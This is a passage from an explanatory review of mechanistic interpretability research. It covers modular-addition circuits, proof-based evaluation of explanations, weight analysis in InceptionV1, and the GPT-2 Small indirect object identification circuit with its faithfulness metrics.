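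A clock face with 0 in place of 12 shows how it works. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, as does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 3 and 9. A network can therefore find a sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. It can do this without multiplication, by averaging two positions and taking an absolute value so that the two ends of a line are treated alike. ReLU neurons can easily produce an absolute value.

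The method struggles with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. In the formula, this weakness appears as an extra factor that shrinks the score when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\left(w(a+b-c)\right)\qquad\text{Pizza: }\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos\left(w(a+b-c)\right)$$

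Here *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of the fixed-attention network's circles, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits and the Clock formula explained 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with that one circle and 100 per cent with six, some of which work best on sums where others fail.

Unlike the competing interpretations of the XOR network, the Clock and the Pizza belong to different networks, and researchers can tell them apart by measurement. Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock as the researchers restored normal attention, and that wider networks switched only at higher levels of attention.

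Many networks used neither method. By a strict criterion, only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. The researchers left the other methods for later study. Nanda and colleagues had reported broadly similar results for different numbers of layers, so the low shares may be partly due to the criterion or the altered attention. Still, adding a few layers seems to have made the two understood algorithms rarer on the same task.

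Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, re-examined the fixed-attention network and found two gaps in its description as a Pizza network. First, its logits as a whole fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit). Second, most neurons also carry a weak second wave at twice their main frequency, which compensates where the Pizza method is weak.

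The other gap was in the neurons themselves. Earlier work had shown what goes into them and what comes out, but not how 512 ReLU neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that they do something close to numerical integration, the schoolbook method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. It has its own offset φ on the input side and almost exactly 2φ on the output side, so the sum over neurons approximates

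$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{s}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(t+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(s-t)$$

where *s* is the angle of *a* + *b* and *t* the angle of the candidate answer. The midpoint of two numbers points along half the summed angle, *s*/2, and the integral turns this into a comparison with the full angle. In the network they studied most closely, the rectangles miss the true area by 3 to 5 per cent. Of 151 networks trained from different starting points, 100 had the expected match between input and output frequencies in every neuron.

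### Turning an explanation into a proof

Even when an explanation accounts for a high share of the variance, people can disagree about whether it is good enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a harder test, using the explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. Such a proof combines a theorem about all networks with a given layout and a calculation on the weights of one of them. Its quality depends on its length, counted in arithmetic operations, and its tightness, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats length as a measure of the explanation's simplicity and tightness as a measure of its accuracy.

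Running a network on every input also proves how accurate it is. The result is exact, but the proof is very long and requires no understanding of how the network works. At the other extreme, the proof that accuracy is at least zero is very short, but the bound is loose. An explanation is useful if it gives a proof much shorter than the exhaustive one, with a bound nearly as tight.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head and no hidden neurons. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one smaller, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they get. The largest number usually dominates, and the networks are right 99.92 per cent of the time on average.

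There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences, and the exhaustive proof takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion. The shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. If the network is correct on every sequence that combines 50 and a final 7 with only 12s, and on every one that combines them with only 31s, then it is also correct when 12 and 31 appear together, as in 12, 50, 31, 7. This is because a mixture of 12s and 31s can't push the output further towards a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only has to check combinations of three values (the maximum, the last number and one other), of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144, with a few variants of each. The researchers also reused intermediate results, which reduced the proof to about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than the exhaustive one.

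| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three values | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two values | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Same, without multiplying out what remains | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

(The last two proofs save little or nothing here. Their advantage would only appear with a larger vocabulary.)

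The gain is much larger for longer sequences. With 20 numbers, the exhaustive proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The three-value proof still guarantees 88.4 per cent and runs in under two minutes. In this case the weights, once understood, give the non-exponential description that Olah hoped for.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, link understanding to compression, since a person who understands some data can reproduce it from something shorter. But they point out that a zip file is also shorter than the original and need not be any more enlightening. Proof length distinguishes understanding from this kind of compression. Zipping the weights would not shorten a proof, because one would still have to unzip them and run the network on every sequence.

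There is some evidence that better explanations get better scores. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for networks whose attention was closer to the simple pattern the proofs assumed. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), Wu and colleagues used a more detailed explanation to get a tighter bound without a longer proof, on a family of tasks that includes modular addition. However, the method can only score explanations that somebody has already found, and Gross and colleagues concede that their proofs taught them nothing qualitatively new about the networks.

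Even a good explanation can give a loose error bound. Yip and colleagues used the rectangles to bound the error of the addition network's neurons without running all the inputs. They could guarantee only that the error was at most 48 to 70 per cent, depending on the frequency, although the actual error was 3 to 5 per cent. They attributed the difference to their incomplete understanding of how overlaps and gaps between the rectangles cancel out.

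### Why small errors grow

The maximum-finding networks show where such slack comes from. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Almost all of the product is one simple pattern, in which the score rises by about 7 points with each step up in the number. Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, which left what looked like noise. When they multiplied the remainders together, the scores in any one row differed by at most 1.85 points, too little to matter much.

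But a short proof is meant to avoid multiplying out the matrices, because that takes a lot of computation. Without the product, one has to bound each leftover matrix separately and assume that the direction each one stretches most lines up with that of the next. Bounding each matrix by the most it can stretch a vector gives a possible difference of about 43 points. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) takes less computation but gives 2,732. The scores of 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so a bound of 2,732 does not rule out that the network ignores the size of the numbers altogether. With cleverer methods, the researchers brought the figure down to 5.7, or to 97 if they never multiplied two of the matrices together.

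In reality the errors point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. A proof can use this only if it shows why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They suggest settling for guarantees that hold in typical cases instead of the worst case.

Depth makes this worse. If a layer can stretch differences in its input by a factor K and contributes a new error δ, the bound on the total error ε grows from layer to layer as

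$$\varepsilon_{l}\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can double the error it receives, the bound on the total error is about 41 after 12 layers and about 168,000 after 24. If no layer could amplify the error it receives, the bound would be 0.12 after 12 layers and 0.24 after 24.

Gross and colleagues did not vary the width of their networks, but random matrices suggest what the effect would be. For a random square matrix with *n* rows, the Frobenius norm exceeds the largest possible stretch by a factor of about √*n*/2. At their width of 32 this is 2.8, close to the 2.9 implied by their figures for the two middle matrices. At 768, the width of GPT-2 Small, it would be about 14, and these factors multiply along a chain of matrices. A wider network therefore makes the easily computed Frobenius bound looser, even if its errors are no more harmful.

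### Beyond toy tasks

Few of the conditions behind these successes hold for a language model. It has far too many possible inputs for anyone to check an approximation on all of them. The correct answer to an addition or maximum-finding problem can be defined in one line, but nobody can define the correct next word of an arbitrary text. A proof about a language model can at best bound its error on a given collection of texts.

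The analysis was also easier because the mathematics already existed. Anyone who knows trigonometry can recognise the Clock once they have seen the waves. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact analysis would be harder for other modular operations, because some have no known algorithm of this kind. The addition network had only one task, and training with a steady pressure towards small weights had removed its memorised answers, whereas a language model has to keep many memorised facts. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models have more and larger circuits.

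Some advantages carry over to larger networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can observe any network exactly, repeat any experiment and intervene wherever they like. Attention heads also compute weighted averages in models of every size, but the three-value argument applies only to networks with one layer and no hidden neurons.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* describes an attempt to avoid writing every proof by hand. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations of many layers at once as combinations of features from a single dictionary. In principle, one recipe could then turn any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds for individual layers of neurons, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning it guaranteed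 nothing.

Part of the error arises because several features act on the same neuron, while the proof treats the strongest one as if it acted alone. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total. A modified crosscoder raised that share to 80 per cent but increased reconstruction error by 20 per cent, and the trade-off looked much the same in models spanning three orders of magnitude in size. This source of error may therefore not get worse with size. Depth remained a problem. Replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved more than 90 per cent of the first layer's contribution to performance, but only 13 per cent of the last layer's. *BlockCert* (2025) instead certifies each block of a transformer separately and adds up the errors, but it has to weight them by how much the blocks can amplify differences, so the total error grows in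 the same way.

Other researchers still use proofs but make narrower claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, for all small changes to one input. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for the substitute networks that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as readable features. They bounded how far the substitute could differ from GPT-2 when words in a sentence were replaced with synonyms. The bound grew towards the later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the growth was not due only to loose proofs.

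Retraining one of these substitutes to make it easier to verify cut its certified error by about 90 per cent. Even so, only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest features were guaranteed to stay among the strongest when synonyms replaced the words. Ladner and Althoff think GPT-2 is partly responsible, because swapping one word for a synonym changed its predicted next word 21 per cent of the time. Their verifiers cannot yet track a set of inputs through the full model, so they check each layer separately. Each certificate covers one layer and the close variants of one sentence, whereas the proofs for the maximum-finding networks cover every possible input.

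## Reading the weights of the image classifier InceptionV1

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, about a hundred of them dog breeds. Unlike addition, this task has no simple rule. The network has 6.8 million weights, roughly 30 times as many as the addition network. In 2020 Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, opened a collaboration to study it neuron by neuron. Distill, the online journal that published their articles, gave the number of neurons as around 10,000 and described this as large but "still on a scale that a group effort could attack".

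*Visualizing Weights*, by Voss and colleagues, describes the group's methods for reading weights. Researchers often published pictures of a vision model's first layer, whose weights connect directly to the red, green and blue of the pixels, but they seldom looked any deeper. Voss and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had mapped weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. This neglect surprised them, because neuroscientists put great effort into wiring diagrams of brains, which show only which neurons connect to which. Neuroscientists would very much like to know how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, and anyone who studies an artificial network has that information from the start.

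### Naming both ends of a weight

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A neuron that responds to curves therefore does so wherever the curve is. The weights between two layers form an array with four dimensions:

$$[\text{relative } x,\ \text{relative } y,\ \text{input channel},\ \text{output channel}]$$

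A channel is one neuron repeated across all positions. A small grid of weights, say 5 × 5, connects each channel in one layer to each channel in the next, with one weight for each offset in position. Two layers of 100 channels each would have 10,000 such grids between them, or 250,000 weights, and doubling the number of channels in both layers would quadruple the number of weights.

To find out what the channels at each end respond to, the group mainly used feature visualisation, in which an algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the image until a neuron responds strongly. The resulting picture then labels the neuron in diagrams. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared these pictures to variable names, saying the pictures are more helpful than a label like "4c:447" but are not decisive evidence of what a neuron does.

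Once we know what two connected neurons detect, many of the grids of weights between them are easy to understand. For example, a neuron that responds to dog heads facing right connects to one that responds to a dog's head and neck, and the weights are positive on the side where the head should be. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from a detector of short, rough curves to a more refined curve detector of the same orientation in the next layer. The strong positive weights lie along an arc, surrounded by weights that are negative or near zero, so the later neuron responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same arc. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detectors.

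One can also visualise all the input channels at a single position in the grid together, each in proportion to its weight. For a neuron that responds to cars, this produces windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. The method gives a quick overview of a neuron, but Voss and colleagues warn that it fails when one position responds to several very different things, because a single picture has to represent them all.

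### Reducing many weights to a few factors

Some groups of neurons are so similar that one can describe their weights together. InceptionV1 has a family of high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine texture on one side meets a smooth area on the other. Such a boundary often occurs at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such neurons before finding them.

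Voss and colleagues analysed six of these detectors using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites a large table of numbers as mixtures of a few shared patterns. Two patterns accounted for much of what the weights do. One combines earlier neurons that respond to fine texture, and the other combines neurons that respond to smooth areas. The six detectors differ mainly in where they place each pattern. A reader who knows this no longer has to study every input separately.

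The patterns are still mixtures. The five largest contributions to the fine-texture pattern range in strength from 0.93 to 0.55, and the five largest to the smooth pattern range from 0.44 to 0.34. The strengths fall so slowly that there is no obvious point at which a reader can ignore the remaining contributions.

### Multiplying layers together

The group estimated how neurons in non-adjacent layers affect each other by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers, and called the result expanded weights. In practice, they replaced every non-linear step with the closest linear one, then computed how much a small change in the earlier neuron would change the later one.

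Expanded weights can reveal a simpler structure than the individual layers do. Neuron 208 in layer mixed3b has strong connections to five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Its expanded weights to the layer before those five show that, together, these connections make neuron 208 respond to an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also let a reader skip InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few to reduce computation and whose neurons are often polysemantic.

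However, the method discards the ReLU steps, and sometimes these do all the work. A boundary detector responds to the edge of an object whichever side has the finer texture. Here is a simplified version, with L and R for the amount of fine texture on the left and right:

- P = ReLU(L − R) responds to fine texture on the left only
- Q = ReLU(R − L) responds to fine texture on the right only
- the boundary detector is P + Q

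To get the expanded weight from L to the boundary detector, one multiplies the weights along each route and adds the results. The route through P gives 1 × 1 and the route through Q gives −1 × 1, so the total is 0. The total for R is also 0.

| L | R | P | Q | Boundary detector | Prediction from expanded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
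| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only texture affects this neuron, yet in the expanded weights texture appears to have no effect on it. On inputs of 0 and 1, the neuron computes XOR. No network can compute XOR without a non-linear step, so any method that leaves out the non-linear steps will miss it.

Voss and colleagues found a neuron in an early layer of InceptionV1 that strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors feeding a boundary detector. Yet the expanded weights between that neuron and the boundary detector are close to zero.

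They mention several remedies but left them for a later article. One is to compute the influence for a particular image. In the example, a small increase in L raises the output when L is larger than R and lowers it when R is larger. Others are to find the strongest influence that any input can produce, or to collect the influences over many images and factorise them. All of these depend on which ReLUs are active, which changes with the input. A layer of 100 ReLU neurons could in principle have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Many never occur (P and Q are never active together), but a reader of the weights has to work out which ones do.

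### The long tail of small weights

Even with names for the neurons and a way to follow indirect effects, there are too many connections to examine. Voss and colleagues generally chose the largest weights, which leaves a long tail of small ones that at some point become impractical to look at. They say they don't know how much of the explanation lies in these small weights.

We can't settle this from the size of individual weights. Suppose a neuron has two weights of 1 and a thousand weights of 0.01, and every input is 1 or −1. The two large weights contribute at most 2. If the small contributions all have the same sign, they add up to 10 and dominate. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically come to about 0.3. The result depends on which inputs tend to occur together, and the weights don't include that information. The junk connections in the one-layer language model posed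 the same problem.

Voss and colleagues thought that polysemantic neurons might make the small weights important, and InceptionV1's car neuron shows why. This neuron, in a middle layer, responds only to cars. Olah and colleagues saw no reason why the next layer couldn't also have a pure car neuron, but the network instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture, later layers can still distinguish them.

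Some of the connections the network uses to detect cars therefore belong to dog neurons. Someone who looked only at such a neuron's largest inputs might see snouts and fur and miss the cars. By 2023 Olah regarded superposition as the central challenge for the field. He argued that until researchers understand it, a network could always have unknown behaviours that appear suddenly. He also said that transformers have much more superposition than vision models.

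A reader can factorise the weights instead of choosing among them, and a few factors often explain much of the variance. But the factors can be polysemantic too. For a boundary detector, one factor mixes the detectors for fine texture on the left with those for fine texture on the right, even though a reader needs to keep the two apart.

Factors are also hard to use with the network's activation function, ReLU. It acts on each neuron separately, so applying it to a sum of several neurons can give a different result. If two neurons receive totals of 2 and −3, ReLU gives 2 and 0, which add up to 2. Adding the totals first gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Finally, each neuron has its own factors, so combining several explanations into a larger one requires translating them back into neurons.

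Voss and colleagues saw some hope in networks with few non-zero weights, but they called it speculative to apply conclusions from these to ordinary networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues later trained language models whose weights are mostly zero in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The project's best evidence that researchers had understood a set of weights came from *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). They worked out how ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves, then set the weights of a small network by hand to implement the same algorithm. Early filters respond to edges at particular angles. Later layers combine these responses to detect short lines, then longer lines and rough curves, and finally curves. The hand-built neurons approximated the trained ones on artificial images of curves with a range of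 radii and orientations.

The circuit involves around 50,000 weights, or 0.7 per cent of the network. That is a lot to understand, but the weights are highly repetitive. The ten detectors do the same thing at different orientations, and many of the neurons that feed them also come in rotated copies. Someone who understands one copy understands the rest, which in effect reduces the number of weights to explain by a factor of about 50, to something like a thousand.

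Other parts of the network are less symmetrical. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four layers, with one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other and then join in neurons that respond to heads facing either way. This mirror symmetry can at most halve the work of reading the circuit, and a circuit for telling two breeds apart may have no symmetry at all. Scaling up the work needed for the curve circuit would therefore be the wrong way to estimate the work needed for the whole network.

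Curve detectors were also favourable because they are not polysemantic. *Curve Detectors*, the group's earlier article on the same neurons, found that they have no meaningful secondary function and that colour, brightness and texture make little difference to them. The hand-built version reproduced the main algorithm but lacked this robustness to colour and texture. Some of what it lacked may be in the smaller weights, many of which Olah and colleagues said they did not understand.

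Even the list of curve detectors was incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary contained more curve detectors, which fill gaps in the known family and which nobody could have found by looking at neurons one at a time. The method also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that were easier to interpret. This makes it easier to identify what a weight connects, but each new feature adds connections to read.

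### Whether larger vision models have more readable neurons

The individual neurons of a bigger network might be easier to interpret. Having more neurons reduces the need to store several features in each one. Vision models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so their features might be more like people's too. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether bigger models are easier to interpret, using nine models that ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million.

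Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that hardly activate it, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 neurons. When the examples were real photographs, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for each of the nine models, though slightly less often for the newest models than for InceptionV1. Synthetic images made by feature visualisation, the group's "variable names", helped less than photographs for every model.

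Even the 80 per cent figure overstates how interpretable the models are, because the two new images were the most extreme in the collection. The researchers repeated the test on two models, using images from the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations, which are still strong. Performance dropped sharply with photographs and almost to chance with synthetic images. People could recognise the images that activated a neuron most strongly without knowing much about its ordinary behaviour.

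The researchers estimated that testing every neuron in InceptionV1 this way, roughly 7,000 by their count, would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. In 2024 Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with software that compares how similar images look. Its scores for individual neurons correlated with the human ones at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. They applied it to more than 70 million neurons in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Models that classified images more accurately had less interpretable neurons on average, and the same trade-off appeared during the training of a single model. Because accurate models differ from others in more than size, this finding does not show that size itself makes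 neurons less interpretable.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the range, which should have been almost no help to participants. People still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for one model and 53.6 per cent for another, apparently by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. The first model had originally scored higher, at 83 per cent against 80, but the second scored further above its own baseline, by about 26 points against 23. The software imitates the same test and probably has the same flaw, so small differences between models in either study mean little.

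Colin and colleagues designed a test in which people clicked where a feature would respond in a new image, instead of choosing between two images. The test used features from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. Other participants described each feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions agreed. All six models were vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four are general-purpose models about the size of ViT-B.

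| Model | Locating the feature (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B is twice as wide as ViT-S and scored higher on both measures. This is the only comparison in which the models differ mainly in size, and the larger one was, if anything, easier to read. The two models did not differ on a third measure, how well the descriptions matched the images. The general-purpose models did worse than ViT-B despite their similar size, which suggests that how a model learns matters more than how big it is.

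The best predictor of a model's scores was how tightly its features concentrate on one part of an image. When a feature responds to a small region, people have something definite to point at. This result is tentative because it rests on only six models, and Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable relationship of this kind among individual neurons. People's confidence did not predict their accuracy, and they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model whose features they were worst at locating.

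## Tracing one task by hand in GPT-2 Small and in Chinchilla

Researchers who study language models usually pick one narrow task and work out which parts of the model carry it out, rather than trying to read the whole network neuron by neuron. Two groups did this by hand with similar tools. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, about 560 times as many.

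### Attention heads and activation patching

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (768 numbers in GPT-2 Small). Each layer reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute the scores for the next token. Only the attention heads move information between lists. In each head, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them.

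*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt". An induction head, a type of attention head, attends to the word that followed the first "Aunt", and the model predicts "Sally" next.

Researchers use activation patching to find the heads that matter for a task. Like the interchange intervention on the XOR network, it copies an activation from one run into another, but the researcher does not need an algorithm in mind beforehand. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". If Mary gives the drink instead, the sentence should end with "John". If copying one head's activation from the second version into the first makes the model more likely to predict "John", that head must carry information that the model uses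 to choose a name.

The usual measure is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. A difference of *d* means the model assigns the right name e^*d* times the probability of the wrong one.

A head can affect the output directly or through other heads. Suppose head A adds 1 to Mary's score and also feeds head B, which adds another 2 as a result. Overwriting A's activation everywhere removes 3 points, its total effect, while overwriting only what A adds to the final score removes 1 point, its direct effect. Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which patches one route at a time, to separate the two.

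Patching takes more computation in larger models. According to *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025), testing *k* parts on *n* examples takes a number of runs proportional to *n* × *k*. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 layers of hidden neurons, so *k* is 156. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 layers of hidden neurons, so *k* is 5,200. Chinchilla therefore needs 33 times as many runs, and each run takes roughly 560 times as much computation. The total is about 19,000 times as much, which is still manageable for a company that can train such a model.

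### Twenty-six heads that find a name

Wang and colleagues chose the "John and Mary" task, formally called indirect object identification. They generated sentences from 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the [place], B gave a [object] to", and used each template with the first two names in either order. They filled in the templates from 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 Small gave the right name the higher probability 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1.

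Other tests gave much lower scores. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that the model preferred the right name only 57 per cent of the time, and concluded that the model cannot do the task. The results evidently depend heavily on the prompts and the scoring method, so the circuit explains how the model handles these templates and perhaps not much else.

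The group worked backwards from the output. They patched in activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which have the same grammar but no obvious answer. This showed which heads directly affect the scores, then which heads affect those heads, and so on. They ended up with 26 heads:

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | record at each word which word came before it |
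| Duplicate-token | 3 | notice that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | supply the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | take over if the name movers fail |

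For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the circuit works like this:

1. At "went", the previous-token heads record that the word before it was "John".
2. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", which they can find because of the record from step 1. Both groups write down where the first "John" stands.
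3. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and collect this information. (S stands for the subject, John.) They pass it to the name movers' queries.
4. The name movers attend to the earlier names, avoid "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

The S-inhibition heads send two signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. To measure each, the researchers patched in these heads' activations from altered sentences. Swapping the two names in the first clause, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. The resulting logit differences were:

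| Name signal | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A false position is enough to make the model answer "John", while a false name only lowers its confidence in "Mary". GPT-2 Small therefore relies mostly on a kind of pointer. The researchers believe this pointer encodes the distance between the two Johns, because adding words at the start of the sentence made no difference, but they could not say exactly what it contains.

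Wang and colleagues used the weights mainly to check the name movers. They multiplied the activations for a name by a head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name, and looked at which tokens the result favoured. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They did not have time to do a similar check on the duplicate-token and induction heads.

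They also left the layers of hidden neurons out of the analysis. The model could still do the task when they removed any one of these layers except the first, but it failed when they removed all the layers after the first. The 26 heads have about 197,000 weights each, or about 5 million in total, which is 4 per cent of the model.

### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the circuit on three criteria. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the activation of every head outside the circuit with its average on the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the full model's performance. But a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness while omitting heads that the model uses.

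Tracing can miss the backup heads, which contributed little until the researchers removed all three name movers. They expected the model to fail, but the backup heads took over and the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent. The researchers suspect that this comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. They used an arbitrary cut-off to select eight backup heads, only four of which behave much like the original name movers.

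Their second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. They remove the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, and compare the average logit differences *F*:

$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

If the model contains a backup component that the circuit lacks, removing the original will hurt the circuit more than the model. For a complete circuit, the gap should be close to zero for every *K*, but 26 heads have 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, and each needs testing on many sentences, so the researchers tested only some of them. The gap was small for random sets and for whole groups of heads. When they searched for bad cases, they found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The 26-head circuit did about as badly on this search as the 13-head one.

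The third criterion, minimality, is that every head is needed. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. Every head passed, although some changed the logit difference by as little as 1 per cent of its original value.

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how one measures it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied the test in ways that all seem reasonable. Wang and colleagues had described particular connections between heads but tested the circuit by overwriting whole heads. When Miller and colleagues overwrote only the connections outside the circuit, which fits the description better, the median score was well over 100 per cent. Scores fell when they used activations from single sentences instead of averages, and when they overwrote heads at every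 position in the sentence. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

The circuit's score also depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing its logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89 per cent. Dividing first gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 138 per cent. Miller and colleagues found the same effect on the real circuit, and its scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent. Scores that large can arise when the full model barely prefers either name, because the divisor is then close to zero.

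Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of test partly defines the task. Replacing activations with averages keeps what all the sentences share, including the fact that a name should come next. Replacing them with zeros removes that too, so the circuit must also include the parts that determine that a name should come next.

### Outside the template

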